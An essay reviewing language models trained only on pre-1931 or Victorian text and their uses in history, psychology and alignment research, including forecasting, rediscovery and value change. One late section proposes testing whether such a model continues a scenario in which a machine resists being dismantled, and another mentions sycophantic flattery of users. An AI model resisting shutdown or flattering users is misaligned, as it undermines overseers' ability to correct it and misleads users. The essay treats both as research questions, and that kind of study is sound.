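A modern reader can misjudge old language, and a modern model brings hindsight to the work. Underwood and colleagues don't think hindsight is purely a handicap. They cite the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that we understand the past by bringing its world into contact with our own, not by recreating it in pure form. They add that any historical model will have to lose some of its purity to become "the kind of thing that can talk to us".

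### Reconstructing beliefs and forecasting elections

Economic historians want to use the models for something closer to measurement. Göttlich and colleagues report that teams in Zurich and at the University of Mannheim presented ways to build models that reconstruct what people in the past believed and forecast elections without knowledge of the result. The Zurich team's model is Ranke-4B. The other team, Cheng, Kranz and Ahnert, prompts a model to adopt a period identity, supplies it with curated historical texts and checks its output for anachronisms. The model still contains later knowledge, so the team plans to train its own base model next.

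Göttlich and colleagues connect the work to Robert Fogel, the economic historian who asked how the American economy would have developed without railways. A model whose training text ends in 1913 might similarly help a researcher study what people expected before the war, when several outcomes still seemed possible. Their post gives no results for beliefs or elections.

Elections are an attractive test because their results are known and they count people who never wrote for publication. They are one of the few tests that could publicly disprove a claim about a whole population. But asking each of Ranke-4B's five versions to predict the next American presidential election would be too easy, because a model that always predicted a Democratic victory would be right every time. The versions stop at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, and Democrats won the elections that followed in 1916, 1932,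 1936, 1940 and 1948.

Each party's share of the vote in every state would be much harder to forecast correctly by luck. The team would also have to compare the model with a simple rule, such as assuming that each state votes as it did last time. A good forecast could also come from leakage, since a few misdated newspapers would be enough to reveal who won.

Even a real success at forecasting elections wouldn't show that a model could reconstruct beliefs about marriage or religion, on which no votes were counted. Newspapers discussed elections constantly and often estimated how regions would vote, so a model could forecast well by repeating the political journalists of its day.

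### Reading a model's inventions

Grigorian and Yaghoobian propose using a model's mistakes as evidence about its sources, and they tried this by giving TimeCapsuleLLM words for things that came after its 1875 cutoff. For "internet", the model produced "the sea, and the sea is its great enemy". For "airplane", it wrote about something built in England that was useless in the open air, then about an air pump. For "computer", it described a right lung "enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus".

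They explain the lung by a chain of associations. "Computer" suggests calculation, calculation suggests statistics, statistics in this period often concerned deaths and life insurance, and those suggest diseased lungs. They call this "ontological repair", meaning that the model interprets something impossible using the concepts available to it. If they are right, such errors could reveal connections in Victorian writing that someone reading page by page would miss.

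But the researchers worked out the chain after seeing the answer, and a clever reader could find a chain for almost any answer. If the model had written about ships, a reader could have linked them to computing through navigation tables. The paper doesn't measure any of the links. The word "computer" also had a meaning in 1875, when observatories employed people called computers to do their calculations. An answer about an astronomer's assistant would have been better evidence that the model had learned from its sources.

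There are more mundane explanations. More than ten thousand of the model's documents are medical, so a small model could easily drift into a case report once its output becomes incoherent. How the software splits words may also matter. A vocabulary built from Victorian text probably has no single token for "internet" or "airplane". If it splits them into parts such as "net" and "air", then "net" would lead the model to fishing nets and the sea, and "air" would lead it to the air pump. That is a guess, but anyone with the model could check it in a few minutes.

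A proper test would generate hundreds of continuations for "computer" and for made-up words of similar length. If diseased lungs came up much more often after "computer", the researchers could search the corpus for passages that link calculation with lung disease. The corpus would then be the evidence, and the model would have helped them decide what to look for in it.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian also gave two scholars of English 20 paragraphs, ten genuine and ten generated by the model, and asked which were which. One scholar accepted four of the generated paragraphs as genuine, while the other identified all ten as generated. But of their 20 combined judgments of the genuine paragraphs, nine were wrong. One scholar rejected a passage from Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded to him like the language of the 1990s.

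Grigorian and Yaghoobian see in this a "crisis of authenticity" in which generated prose undermines the cues scholars rely on, but two readers are too few to support that claim. The scholar who caught every generated paragraph called 14 or 15 of the 20 paragraphs machine-made, so the perfect score came partly from general suspicion. The study also had no group of readers who hadn't been told about a machine, so we can't tell whether the generated prose or the warning caused that suspicion.

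One of the accepted fakes was a passage about life in a country parish, which the scholar judged authentic because it was "boring as hell". It is still a useful warning because it quoted a "Treatise on Practical Agriculture" by a Dr. D'Arblay, which the model appears to have made up.

### An experiment on people living now

The uses described so far treat a model as evidence about the past. Yakura and colleagues instead studied how exposure to such a model affects people today. Many people believe that morality has declined. The psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert documented this belief in 2023 and consider it largely an illusion, partly because people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality have stayed about the same over decades of surveys. Yakura and colleagues asked whether encountering the attitudes of 1930 would weaken the belief.

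They recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. The participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good". They learned which kind of model they would be using only after giving these ratings. They asked it a few questions, then tried to predict its verdicts and reasons on four of the twelve moral questions, with up to three attempts at each and feedback after every attempt. After another free conversation, they rated all three periods again. A typical session took 22 minutes.

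The main score compares two differences:

perceived change = rating of people today − rating of people 100 years ago

effect = perceived change afterwards − perceived change before

Suppose a participant gives people today a 4 and people a century ago a 6. The perceived change is −2, a decline. If the ratings afterwards are 4 and 5, the perceived change is −1. The effect for this participant is −1 − (−2), or +1, so the perceived gap between past and present has narrowed by one point.

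| | talkie | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago, before | 5.49 | 5.54 |
| Rating of people 100 years ago, after | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| Perceived change, before | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| Perceived change, after | 0.07 | −0.54 |
| Average effect | 0.87 | 0.08 |

The effect was 0.79 points larger with talkie (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Psychologists usually call a difference of this size medium (Cohen's d = 0.56, which is the difference divided by the typical spread of individual effects, about 1.4 points). Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. The participants who used talkie came to think less of the past, and on average they no longer saw any decline.

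A second set of ratings, on how well people lived up to their values, showed a smaller difference of 0.61 points. Participants who used talkie were also more likely to say that the session had changed how they saw the past and present. There was little sign that using it made them reconsider their own values.

### What a valid experiment needs

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments of this kind, and their own study meets some better than others.

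1. Researchers must say which texts the model rests on and what it can represent. The team describes talkie's corpus and says plainly that the model doesn't show what people in 1930 believed.
2. The cutoff must hold for the whole system that participants use, including its chat training, prompts and any safety filter. This is the weakest point. Talkie has leaked facts about the New Deal, a modern model judged its chat training, and the paper doesn't seem to report a test of the assembled system for later knowledge.
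3. Researchers must specify what participants encountered, because their choice of questions and answers can create the very contrast that they then report. The team fixed the twelve answers in advance and documented how it chose them, but participants could take the free conversations anywhere.
4. The comparison must support the causal claim. The team credits the effect to talkie as a whole and not to its cutoff alone.

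GPT-5.5 and talkie differed in size, training, style and ability, and talkie was harder to predict. The participants' expectations also differed, because each group knew whether its model came from the world of 1930. Someone who has just been told about a 1930 model and is then asked about the morality of people a century ago can probably guess what the researchers are interested in.

One result hints that something like this happened. Talkie also lowered people's ratings of those who lived 20 years ago more than GPT-5.5 did, even though talkie's text contains almost nothing about 2006. The researchers suggest that participants who had lowered their ratings for 1930 then adjusted their ratings for 2006 because it falls between 1930 and the present. That is plausible, but a general reluctance to praise the past after such a session would produce the same pattern.

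It would help to repeat the study with talkie's matched modern model and to add a third group that reads real newspaper extracts from 1930 on the same questions. If the extracts worked as well as talkie, the effect would come from encountering old opinions, and a historical model wouldn't be needed to produce it. A fourth group could use a modern model playing someone from 1930, which would show whether the absence of later knowledge matters. Participants gave their second ratings minutes after the session, so no one knows whether the change lasts.

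The choice of subjects matters too. The rating scale covers kindness and honesty, but the game was about wives, race, sex and punishment, subjects on which old attitudes look worst to most people now. A game about visiting sick neighbours or repaying debts might have had no effect, or the opposite effect.

It is also hard to call the result a correction, because the participants revised their opinion of people 100 years ago after using a model that, by the team's own account, doesn't represent those people. If the writers in talkie's corpus were harsher about working wives or interracial marriage than contemporaries who weren't published, some participants may have replaced one mistaken picture of the past with another. The experiment shows that a historical model can change what people believe about history, but not whether their new beliefs are more accurate, and there are no surveys from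 1930 to check them against.

### Who should see the offensive answers?

The participants used talkie through a moderated interface and learned in a debriefing that its answers weren't the researchers' views. People who download the model get no such explanation. Makers and critics of these models disagree about how much protection there should be.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that developers should leave the models' output alone. A Victorian model trained never to connect progress with conquest would be more pleasant to talk to, but useless for studying how Victorians justified the empire. Grigorian and Yaghoobian say such training would falsify the record, and they call their policy "archival honesty". They don't recommend these models as everyday chatbots, and want to keep specialised models for scholars separate from the safer ones the public uses. However, anyone can download TimeCapsuleLLM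 for free.

Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) argues that the bigoted views in talkie's output belonged largely to a white elite, and criticises talkie's makers for doing so little to keep users away from those views. The makers had described guardrails as putting a thumb on the scale, but Active History replies that the choice of training texts had already biased the output.

A model trained on a corpus that leaves out most of the population isn't neutral, even if nobody adjusts its output. But guardrails are a poor remedy for this fault. They would stop talkie from insulting people, but its polite opinions on wages, servants or schooling would still come from the same narrow group of writers, and users would have even less reason to notice. Telling users whose writing the model learned from, or showing real passages from the period next to each answer, would deal with the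 misattribution more directly.

The plan to offer Ranke-4B only to researchers would keep offensive answers away from casual users without training those answers out of the model, so it meets Grigorian and Yaghoobian's main objection. It would also let the makers decide who counts as a researcher. A sceptical historian, or someone from a community that the model disparages, might need the makers' permission to check their claims.

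## What can alignment researchers learn from them?

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. A historical language model is useful to them because they know what happened after its cutoff, and its training data doesn't cover that period unless later text leaked in. They can ask it for a forecast, an invention or a moral conclusion and, if the answer is good, be fairly sure that the model didn't copy it.

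Evans proposed many of these uses in his talk on vintage models. Levine and colleagues tried a few of them with talkie, but researchers have so far proposed many more uses than they have tried.

| Use | Done so far | Still a hope |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | measuring talkie's surprise at later events | scoring real forecasts against outcomes |
| Learning an unknown skill | very simple Python programs | writing longer programs |
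| Invention | GPT-1900's training on puzzles in physics | finding general relativity from earlier text |
| Moral argument | apparently nothing | arguing a model into a later view |
| Tracing statements about AI | an experiment on modern models, anecdotes from talkie | a controlled test on a historical model |

### Forecasting

Evans borrows the idea of a back-test from finance. A team would take a model trained on text up to 2019, add the search tools and prompting methods that AI forecasters use, and score its predictions for the years up to 2024. He is most interested in whether the model, given the first reports of the pandemic, could have predicted the next six months. ChronoGPT, the series of yearly models built for forecasting, comes closest to what he describes.

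In a simpler test, Levine and colleagues calculated how many bits per byte talkie needed for each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*, then averaged the results by decade. Surprise, measured this way, rose for events after the 1930 cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They call this an early attempt to understand how the model anticipates the future.

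The curve is consistent with some foresight, which would make 1935 less surprising to a model than 1965. But differences in vocabulary could produce the same curve without any foresight, since descriptions of 1935 share more names and words with the training text. Facts about the New Deal and the Second World War that leaked into Talkie may also have made the 1930s and 1940s look easier to predict than the 1950s.

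A better test would compare each event with one that could have happened but didn't. "Roosevelt defeats Hoover" and "Hoover defeats Roosevelt" contain the same words, so a difference in probability can't come from unfamiliar vocabulary. If a model with no later text leaked into its training data gave the true version the higher probability in well over half of hundreds of such pairs, that would be evidence that it can forecast.

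Levine and colleagues hope to learn how forecasting improves as models grow. Kocur cites 2021 research that found language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger doesn't fix this by itself. The finding suggests that larger models may have the same trouble, though predicting the wording of a text isn't the same as predicting events.

### Python and physics

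Levine and colleagues' Python test asks whether a model can learn a skill that didn't exist before its cutoff. They gave the same problems to pairs of models of the same design, one trained on pre-1931 text and one on the web. Allowing 100 tries at each problem makes the measure a generous one:

chance of solving a problem = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

Here p is the chance that a single try works. If p is 1%, a model has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 independent tries.

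Even on this measure, the historical models did far worse than their partners, which had seen code in training. They did improve slowly with more training computation. Levine and colleagues think the best solution, the decoding function that talkie made by changing one sign, "suggests an understanding of inverse functions".

That may be right, but the prompt already contained nearly the whole answer. A model that copied the function with an occasional random slip might also produce the right answer once in 100 tries. One could find out by checking whether the model changes the sign more often when asked for a decoder than when asked for the same function under a new name. As it stands, the test shows that a historical model can sometimes adapt a pattern in an unfamiliar notation when the prompt includes examples.

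A harder test is whether a model can come up with inventions or discoveries made after its training data ends. Evans suggests training a model on everything up to 1989 to see whether it can come up with the web or quantum computing, or stopping at 1600 to see whether it can find Newton's laws. Levine and colleagues give as examples a 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and a 1942 photocopying patent. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

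The GPT-1900 project has made a start on physics. Hla trained the base model further on physics texts, taught it to converse, and then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of light from hot objects, and radioactive decay. Hla's model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a physics score of 0.58 for one version and describes that version as an earlier milestone toward a better one.

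This falls well short of rediscovery. The person or program scoring the explanations needs to know roughly what later physicists concluded, so each reward is a small hint about the answer. Hla also picked the point in training where the test score was highest, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on fresh puzzles.

The cutoff is doubtful too. Another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", and the version that scored 0.58 seems to start from that base. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the chat model that the physics models are built on was trained on physics texts from as late as 1904. Max Planck explained the light from hot objects in 1900 by proposing that energy comes in fixed amounts, so the training text may have contained the solution to one of the puzzles. Hla has also built a series of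 models from pre-1900 text only, and results from those would be more informative.

The same chat model is a poor choice for studying values because Hla tuned it on 32,489 conversation pairs after removing strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments".

Researchers who only want to tell reasoning from recall can avoid weak historical models by testing strong models in invented worlds. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) does this with invented laws of physics, which leading models have to infer and state formally before making predictions and reviewing the result. This kind of test doesn't show whether a model could have made scientists' actual discoveries from what the scientists had to work with.

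### Arguing a model into a later view

Researchers could run a moral version of these tests by taking a model with an early cutoff and trying to persuade it, by argument alone, of a moral conclusion that became common only later. Nobody seems to have published an attempt. Evans doesn't mention the idea. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people could confront a historical model with present-day ideas, but they want to study the people.

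It would be worth testing whether a model trained on old text can follow an argument from premises common in that text to a conclusion that the text rejects. Developers now train models on the values of the 2020s, and later generations may reject some of those values. If the historical model could follow such an argument, there would be some reason to hope that people could correct a present-day model in the same way.

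Married women's paid work would be a poor choice of conclusion for the test, because writers had defended it long before 1913, and an argument might only move the model from imitating some writers of the period to imitating others. Marriage between two men would be better, since hardly anyone argued for it in English print before 1931. TypewriterLM is a good candidate for the test because researchers can search its training text for such arguments.

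The argument should use premises that writers of the period accepted and no facts from after the cutoff. It should leave out the conclusion, because a model can repeat a conclusion it was given. For example, a researcher could write that marriage encourages steady affection and mutual care, that the law lets couples who are too old to have children marry, and that a law limiting liberty should prevent some harm. The researcher would then ask the model what follows for two men who wish to marry.

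The harder problem is telling persuasion from mere agreement. Chatbots often agree with whatever the user seems to believe, and a base model may continue a debate in favour of the speaker who appears to be winning. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a study of people who talked with chatbots, faces a similar problem, since participants may go along outwardly without changing their minds. The researchers therefore looked at whether the change lasted for weeks. With a model this wouldn't help, because an ordinary conversation leaves its parameters unchanged and the next one starts afresh. A fair test would need other controls:

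- A bad argument for the same conclusion, equally long and confident, would show how much the model gives way to pressure.
- A good argument for the opposite conclusion would show whether it follows any competent speaker.
- Questions that the argument affects but doesn't mention, such as whether one of the men should inherit from the other, would show whether the change goes beyond the words in the prompt.
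- A question from a new speaker, who gives no opinion or is plainly hostile, would show whether the change depends on pleasing the first one.

The first control gives a simple measure:

effect of the argument = approval after the good argument − approval after the bad one

In an invented example, a model might approve in 2% of its answers at the start, 40% after the good argument and 36% after the bad one. The good argument then raises approval by 38 points and the bad one by 34, so only 4 points are due to the quality of the argument.

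The model also has to be able to follow an argument. Yakura and colleagues did not make free conversation the main part of their experiment, partly because talkie has trouble staying coherent over a long exchange. Researchers could first try an argument with the same structure on a dull subject, such as road tolls. If the model can't follow that one, they can't infer anything about its values from its refusal on marriage. They should also use the base model, to avoid the influence of the modern judge in talkie's chat training.

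### ProgressGym and nine centuries of values

In 2024, Qiu and colleagues tried to make moral change measurable with ProgressGym. They worried about value lock-in, in which AI systems learn the values of their own time, reinforce them in users, and then learn from those users again. If that had happened in 1800, it might have slowed the abolition of slavery. They wanted alignment methods that could keep up with moral change or anticipate it.

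ProgressGym treats each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first as one step. At each step, an AI system questions a language model that stands in for the people of that century, then trains on the answers. The stand-ins are the retrained versions of Llama 3, a smaller and a larger one for each century. A program measures how closely two models match on the 19 value scores.

There are three tasks:

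1. In PG-Follow, the AI system has to match the values of the current century as they change.
2. In PG-Predict, it has to match later centuries as well. For each century, the program takes the system's best match with that century or any later one, then adds up the results. A system that matches the twenty-first century gets credit at every point in the sum, while one that matches the thirteenth gets full credit only once.
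3. In PG-Coevolve, the influence runs both ways. The system's output becomes training text for the stand-in, and the score depends on how close the stand-in's values end up to those of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared two kinds of method. "Lifelong" methods retrain the system on each new century's preferences. "Extrapolative" methods forecast preferences first and train on the forecast. In the simplest version that follows a trend, the forecast continues the last change at the same rate:

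next value = 2 × current value − previous value

If support for some practice was 0.5 in one century and 0.3 in the next, the forecast is 0.1.

Forecasting didn't clearly help. With DPO, the training method that talkie's makers also used, the lifelong system scored 31.7 on PG-Predict and a system that followed the trend scored 30.1. On PG-Coevolve, the lifelong system scored 36.7 and the trend-following system scored 39.0. Which approach did best also depended on the training method. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

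The stand-ins may be a bigger problem than the methods. Their moral concerns barely differ from century to century, so a system could do fairly well on PG-Follow while hardly changing. Models trained from scratch would remove the shared modern starting point. Qiu and colleagues set up a public leaderboard and invited others to add tasks, but nobody seems to have run the three tasks on models trained from scratch. There isn't enough text from the earliest centuries to train them, so a from-scratch version would probably have to go decade by decade and cover only about the last two hundred years.

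### Where statements about AI come from

A modern chatbot's statement that it fears being switched off could have several sources. Its training text contains science fiction, essays on AI risk and other chatbots' conversations, and its post-training contains examples of how an AI assistant should describe itself. A historical model was trained on almost none of this, so researchers can use it to separate the causes. If it produced the same statements, imitation of modern writing about AI couldn't be the explanation.

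No one seems to have run a controlled experiment of this kind on a historical model. The nearest one uses modern models with published training data. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gave forty prompts to Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of small open models, at 66 points during pretraining, and to OLMo 2 after each of three later stages. This produced about 90,000 continuations. Šekrst also counted how often relevant phrases appeared in the training text.

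Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used afterwards. Those dialogues contain about 0.6 billion tokens, roughly 0.015% of the 4 trillion used in pretraining. Training on them made the model speak as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed claims to be conscious. Most of this self-description disappeared when the formatting that marks each speaker's turn was removed. When asked for its own diary, the finished model described an ordinary human day.

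Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim of consciousness. The models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold in the same form for leading chatbots. Pythia's training text predates the spread of chatbot transcripts but still includes much modern writing about computers and robots. A historical model would be a cleaner starting point because its training text would exclude that writing.

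There are only anecdotes about talkie. In a forum post, *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, it answers as an unmarried man born in Virginia in 1856 who had studied law at Princeton. That fits Šekrst's finding about base models, but the reply isn't surprising because the question asked for human terms. In a Hacker News thread, *Talkie*, it answered a user's question about the future of computers by describing clerks who would work "from ten to six". According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Duvenaud doesn't think the models can yet work out their own cutoff date.

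A real experiment would have to explain to the model what it is, using words found in its training text. Researchers could describe an engine that answers letters, give the engine a task, and add that its owner plans to dismantle it. They would then count how often the engine resists in the model's continuations, and repeat the test with talkie's matched modern model. If the engine resisted equally often with both models, modern stories about AI would look less important as a cause. But the historical model might be imitating people, who object to being killed, so the resistance wouldn't show that training had given the model an aim of its own.

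Old text also includes thinking machines. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) discusses whether machines might come to dominate people, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in English in 1923, artificial workers exterminate humanity. A 1913 cutoff excludes only the play. Researchers could remove such works and train again, much as Tice and colleagues did with modern text about AI.

Levine and colleagues hope more broadly that historical models can help show whether a habit comes from language in general or only from the web. Nearly all present-day models learned from the web, directly or through other models' output, so a habit found in all of them could have either source. If talkie also tended to flatter its users, for example, the web would be a less likely explanation. Its modern judge could still have caused the flattery, so the comparison should begin with base models.

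### Weak models and a single history

All these uses would benefit from better models. Both versions of talkie scored below 25% on Chronologic's questions of knowledge and inference, while Underwood and colleagues scored Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 98%. When a model as weak as talkie fails to invent something or follow an argument, we can't tell whether the cause is its training text or its limited ability.

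Evans anticipated this problem, estimating that a strong model might need 50 trillion words and cost $200 million or more to train. Talkie had 260 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of that. He suggests training a weak model on clean text from 1900, then training a better one on its paraphrases of the documents. The paraphrases would add more wording but no new information about the period, and they could multiply any leaks. He also suggests letting a historical model pass some tasks to a modern one, which also risks leaks.

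A later cutoff is the easier solution. Most of the good scientific and economic text from before 2021 exists in digital form, so a model with a 2021 cutoff could be strong enough for serious forecasting. But moral views have changed much less since 2021 than since 1913, so such a model is less useful for studying moral change.

Modern judges cause a different problem in each test. They can reward the right answer in physics, favour present-day views in moral argument, and, in questions about AI, teach a model how chatbots usually talk about themselves. Base models avoid these problems, but they perform even worse.

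The last problem is that history happened only once, and more computing can't solve that. Researchers can score a forecaster on thousands of separate events, but large moral changes are few and connected. The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes shared people and arguments, so a method that predicts both hasn't passed two independent tests. Evans's idea of mixing Chinese and Western texts that no scholar of the time could have read together would create a different past, but we would have no record of what followed from it.

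Later views also aren't always better. Eugenics was a marginal idea in 1880, widely respected by the 1920s and discredited after the Second World War. Someone who persuaded an 1880 model to support eugenics would have brought it to a view that later became common. ProgressGym has the same difficulty, because two of its tasks count closeness to later centuries as progress. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about which direction is better, but a system that correctly predicted a moral decline would still get credit for progress under that scoring. Any test of moral argument should therefore include some later views that people have since abandoned, to see whether the model is persuaded of those as easily as of views that lasted.
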